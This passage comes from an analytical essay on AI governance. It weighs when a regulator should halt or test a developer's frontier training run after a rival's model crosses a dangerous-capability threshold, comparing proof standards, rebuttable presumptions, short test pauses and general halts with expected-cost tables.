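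| 20 times | 5% | Halt | Halt | Halt |

A's crossing changes the decision about B's run only when the cut-off lies between the old probability and the new one. For a rise from 20 to 44 percent, that requires H to be between 1.3 and 4 times C. For a rise from 20 to 65 percent, H has to be between 0.5 and 4 times C. If H is 20C, the prior was already above the cut-off, and the regulator should have halted B's run before A reported anything. If H equals C, a rise to 44 percent is not enough to justify a halt.

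A trigger is useful over a wider range of H when the prior is low. If A's crossing raises the probability from 2 to 17 percent, it changes the decision for any H between about 5 and 49 times C. The ratio of the top of the range to the bottom always equals the likelihood ratio, which is about 10 here and about 3 for the rise from 20 to 44 percent.

This helps explain why some of the people most worried about AI don't want to wait for a trigger. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. With an H that large, almost any prior exceeds the cut-off, so their draft treaty would ban large runs whether or not any model had crossed a threshold. Someone who thinks H is less than half of C, however, wouldn't halt B's run even at 65 percent. Halting B only after A crosses makes most sense to people who think the harm would be serious but consider it unlikely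 until they see A cross.

### Testing before deciding

A regulator can often have B's model tested before deciding, but the test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two limits that Pauker and Kassirer added to their rule for this reason. If the probability of disease is below the lower limit, a doctor shouldn't treat even if the test is positive, and if it is above the upper limit, a doctor should treat even if the test is negative.

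Suppose a test misses 20 percent of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of safe ones. A positive result multiplies the odds of danger by 8 (0.8/0.1), and a negative result multiplies them by 0.22 (0.2/0.9). If H is 4C, the cut-off is 20 percent and the limits are 3 and 53 percent. If the probability of danger is 44 percent before the test, a negative result lowers it to 15 percent, so B can continue. If it is 65 percent, a negative result still leaves it at 29 percent, so the regulator should halt the run without waiting for this test.

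If H is 20C, the cut-off is 5 percent. The same test can't clear B even if the probability of danger starts at 44 percent, because a pass would only lower it to 15 percent. To clear B, the test would have to miss fewer than about 6 percent of dangerous models.

Testing also takes time. The next table shows expected costs as multiples of C, assuming that H is 4C, that a full halt lasts a year, and that B pauses for four weeks during testing, which costs a thirteenth of C.

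| Probability of danger | Let the run continue | Halt for a year | Pause and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 44% | 1.76 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 65% | 2.60 | 0.35 | 0.63 |

Four weeks should be enough for automated tests. SecureBio began testing GPT-5.5 three weeks before OpenAI released it. Running trials with human novices and assessing thresholds that depend on judgement take longer. METR needed twelve weeks to publish its review of Anthropic's August risk report. With a twelve-week pause, testing at 44 percent would cost 0.64C, and a year-long halt would be better.

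The miss rate depends partly on how many attempts the testers make. A model that completes a network attack in 30 percent of attempts has a 3 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of attempts fails all ten 35 percent of the time, and testers would need about 30 attempts to bring that down to 4 percent.

It also depends on how far past the threshold the model is. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, treat test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. In their model, the chance of missing a crossing is

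exp(−∫ from y* to y of r(u) du)

where y* is the threshold, y is the model's true level, and r(u) is how sensitive the tests are at each level in between. Suppose r is constant and the tests miss 37 percent of models that are one month of progress past the threshold. They then miss 14 percent at two months and 5 percent at three. If A's model only just crossed, a dangerous model of B's is also more likely to be close to the threshold, where tests are least reliable.

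A regulator can reduce the misses by setting the alarm level below the threshold, but this causes more false alarms. Bova and colleagues' formula can't show that increase because they assume that a model never passes a test above its true level.

Whether B should stop training during the test depends on when the harm could happen. If the harm could happen only after release, B can keep training while the testers work, as long as it doesn't release the model. If someone could steal a checkpoint, or B is already using the model to speed up its own research, each week spent waiting for the results carries some risk. In that case, the regulator can apply the decision rule to the testing period alone, using C and H for those weeks.

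Waiting is most dangerous when the harm compounds. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in complex systems, acting late "can be orders of magnitude costlier than early intervention". This concern applies well to an AI that helps build its own successor, but less to a model whose main danger is misuse by customers, because the developer can still withhold that model.

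### Proof for each run

The most demanding standard lets a regulator halt B only after a test shows that B's own model has crossed the threshold. The best argument for it is that different developers' models differ so much in capability at the same compute that a regulator relying on A's result could easily halt a developer whose model is harmless.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote several people who favour a high standard of evidence, though none of them was discussing this kind of halt:

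- Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that before governments adopt "highly committal policy", the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard".
- Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems".
- Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, because they saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".
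- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their book *AI Snake Oil*, reject estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence altogether, since "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions".

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong against a single number for the chance of catastrophe, but weaker against estimates of an ability such as completing a network attack, because testers can measure that ability directly in many models.

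Companies' safety policies already work roughly this way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes an "if-then" structure in which a developer checks whether its model could enable extreme harm and, if so, decides whether safeguards make further training or release acceptable. The report warns developers against becoming "overly speculative" about how harm could arise. But it says these policies are meant for harms that could be sudden or irreversible, which is a reason not to wait for proof.

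The main objection to this standard is that B can avoid producing proof by not testing. Casper and colleagues argue that demanding too much evidence before acting makes the evidence harder to get, because companies disclose selectively and have reasons not to document dangers. They also note that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 percent, so a few harmless models from B would be weak evidence that its next one is safe.

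Even so, they accept part of the case for high standards. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation. A halt is substantive regulation, while a duty to test and report is process regulation. By this reasoning, A's crossing the threshold is a better basis for requiring B to test than for requiring it to stop.

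### A presumption that developers can rebut

Under this standard, once A's model crosses the threshold, every run above a certain compute level is presumed dangerous. B has to stop unless it can show by testing that its own run is safe. The EU similarly presumes systemic risk based on compute, but its presumption leads only to extra duties rather than a halt.

The best argument for a presumption is that B has the information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of international law, cites Judge Weeramantry's dissent in a case about French nuclear tests. He reasoned that the burden of proof should shift because the party causing a threat may hold most of the information about it. The study also describes a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic, under which states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste had to report studies showing that the dumping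 would be harmless.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise says developers should be responsible for demonstrating safety. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests introducing this in stages. Developers would first notify the government of planned frontier runs, later submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually need approval in advance, as with rocket launches. According to the paper, this would add little burden because companies already assess risks when they plan such runs.

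International law gives this approach only partial support. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* acknowledges that a full reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held, in a dispute over pulp mills, that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden. The paper's argument for shifting the burden to AI developers is about putting products on the market, and a halt on an untested run would come much earlier.

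The strongest practical objection is that safety is harder to show than danger. One successful attack demonstrates a capability, but repeated failures can't rule it out, and B can't test a model it hasn't finished training. Compute is also a crude way to choose which runs to presume dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends mechanisms for updating or replacing them. Casper and colleagues think compute may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

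### What a rebuttal should contain

A rebuttal should address the reasons for suspecting B's run in the first place. It would need at least:

- results from the test on which A's model crossed, with the same tools and token budget and enough attempts to keep the miss rate low
- results from a checkpoint that the testers chose and briefly post-trained
- a forecast of the finished model's score, with a margin of error, and the compute at which B will test again
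- for biology, an account of what B filtered out of its training data and how easily someone could put it back

B would also have to prove that the testers had the right model. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing cryptographic hashes of the model's weights, because altering the weights changes the hash. They also recommend keeping test questions private so that developers can't train for them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires far more from runs in its monitored range, including all the training code and supervised access to all the training data.

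Alaga and Schuett propose a higher bar for resuming than for pausing, with harder and more varied tests. This makes sense for a rebuttal too. A score just below the threshold shouldn't be enough when the forecast for the finished model is uncertain by ten points.

B shouldn't judge its own rebuttal, and neither should its rivals, which could gain from keeping it halted. In the legally binding version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a regulator decides after hearing an independent auditor's recommendation. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers giving a council of experts a similar role in relaxing a treaty's limits. He warns that governments might disagree with the council about how much weight to give different harms, and might see its power as a loss of sovereignty. One solution is for testers to estimate only the probability that B's model crosses the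 threshold, while an accountable government decides on C and H, and therefore on the cut-off.

Everyone can check the answer to a narrow question, but that answer may not capture how dangerous the model is. Finke describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and verifiability.

### A short pause for tests

A regulator could also pause every comparable run for a few weeks and have all of them tested. The best argument for this is that a short pause causes little disruption. With the error rates above and H at 4C, pausing to test is better than letting a run continue once the probability of danger exceeds about 5 percent, while a year-long halt without a test is justified only above 20 percent.

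The draft treaty has a similar emergency power. The head of its technical body could lower the compute limits immediately if inaction posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's executive council approved it. An automatic end date protects developers from a pause prolonged by slow testing. But it could also let a dangerous run resume before the tests are finished, so the regulator needs testers and equipment ready in advance.

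Pauses can go wrong in other ways. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading developer might trigger one dishonestly to delay its competitors. Developers might also keep improving their methods on small models, then make a sudden jump when the pause ends. Neither risk seems decisive against a four-week pause, which gives little time for new research and little commercial advantage. The worry that Chinese developers would catch up is also weaker for a short pause, since Epoch AI found that Chinese models have always been at least four months behind the frontier.

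The more serious objection is that testing may not settle whether to halt the run. When the probability is high or H is very large, B stays above the cut-off even after a negative result from an ordinary test, and the regulator still has to choose between a long halt and a risky run.

### A precautionary halt of every run

Scher and colleagues make the fullest case for a broad halt. Because no one can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, they want to "set conservative limits on AI development, rather than risk overshooting catastrophic thresholds". They also argue that governments must stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to control its use as well as further training. They think a halt by cautious developers alone would achieve little, and estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up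 in about six months.

The precautionary principle offers some legal support for halting an untested run. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* adds that governments defending health measures under world trade rules may rely on a respected minority of scientists. EU courts have accepted precautionary restrictions under uncertainty if they are objective and don't discriminate. A halt on every run above a stated compute level would meet those conditions more easily than one that singles out B.

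Critics object that precaution would mean giving up some of AI's benefits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes McGinnis, who contrasts "the certainty of substantial benefits" from AI with existential risks on which there is no consensus. He would postpone regulation aimed at those risks until regulators know more. Castro and McLaughlin warn that precaution would "limit innovation and discourage adoption".

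Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form of the principle is "literally paralyzing", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and requires regulation even without evidence that significant harm is likely. A general halt could delay new medicines and better defences against cyberattacks, and hand the lead to a developer that ignores the halt. Strict precaution would therefore forbid both the halt and the training runs. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* makes the same criticism of the strong version, which it distinguishes from a weaker one limited to serious or irreversible damage.

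Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the principle allows for trade-offs and does not require eliminating all risk. He sees it as a way to make firms research the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt. On that reading, the principle gives more support to a presumption that B can rebut than to a halt that B can do nothing to end.

The decision rule avoids Sunstein's paralysis because C includes the risks of halting, so the rule always favours one option unless both have the same expected cost. But the rule requires a probability, and Sunstein makes an exception for potential catastrophes when no one can assign them a probability. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, he accepts a large margin of safety in such cases but still wants regulators to achieve it by the least costly means. A general halt is hard to justify by that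 standard if compulsory testing would prevent nearly as much harm.

A halt would also need a way to end. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed sets criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. He recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming development safely. But developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend that time preparing larger runs.

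### Counting the errors

Suppose A's crossing leaves ten untested runs, each with a 30 percent chance of being dangerous. On average, three are dangerous and seven are safe. A general halt would stop the seven safe runs, while halting none would let the three dangerous ones continue. The general halt is better if H is more than 2.3 times C.

The table compares these options with the others, again assuming that tests miss 20 percent of dangerous models and raise false alarms for 10 percent of safe ones. It also assumes that only half the developers test when a rule leaves the choice to them. Developers who test under the presumption do so in advance and avoid a pause. The last three columns show the total cost as a multiple of C, including a thirteenth of C for each run in the short pause.

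| Standard | Safe runs halted | Dangerous runs left | H = C | H = 4C | H = 20C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 0 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 60 |
| Proof for each run | 0.35 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 7.6 | 36 |
| Rebuttable presumption | 3.85 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| Short pause, all tested | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 13 |
| General halt | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The short pause is the best choice when H is C or 4C, although requiring proof is nearly as good when H equals C. The general halt becomes better than the short pause once H exceeds about 9C, and it is the best choice when H is 20C. With better tests that missed only 5 percent of dangerous models, H would have to exceed 37C before the general halt became the better choice.

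The presumption does badly when H is small because it halts every safe run whose developer doesn't test. But the threat of a halt gives developers a strong reason to test. If all ten developers tested, the loss at H = 4C would fall from 5.1C to 3.1C, which is less than the loss from the short pause.

These totals count three dangerous models as three times as harmful as one. For some harms, such as losing control of an AI or the release of a pandemic virus, one dangerous model could be enough to cause the catastrophe. If the ten runs are independent, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one is dangerous, and a 46 percent chance that at least one dangerous run gets through the tests. Testing therefore removes 80 percent of the dangerous runs but cuts the chance of having at least one by only about half. This is a good argument for a broader halt when a single failure would be catastrophic.

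The runs aren't independent, because the same uncertainty about how hard the threshold is to reach applies to all of them. With a correlation of 0.5, there is about a 25 percent chance that none of the ten is dangerous, compared with 3 percent if they were independent. When at least one is dangerous, four are on average. A general halt would therefore be unnecessary about a quarter of the time, and Alaga and Schuett worry that false alarms would make people take later warnings less seriously. Because the runs are correlated, the first few test results are also evidence about the rest, so a regulator with few testers could start with the largest runs and release or halt the others sooner.
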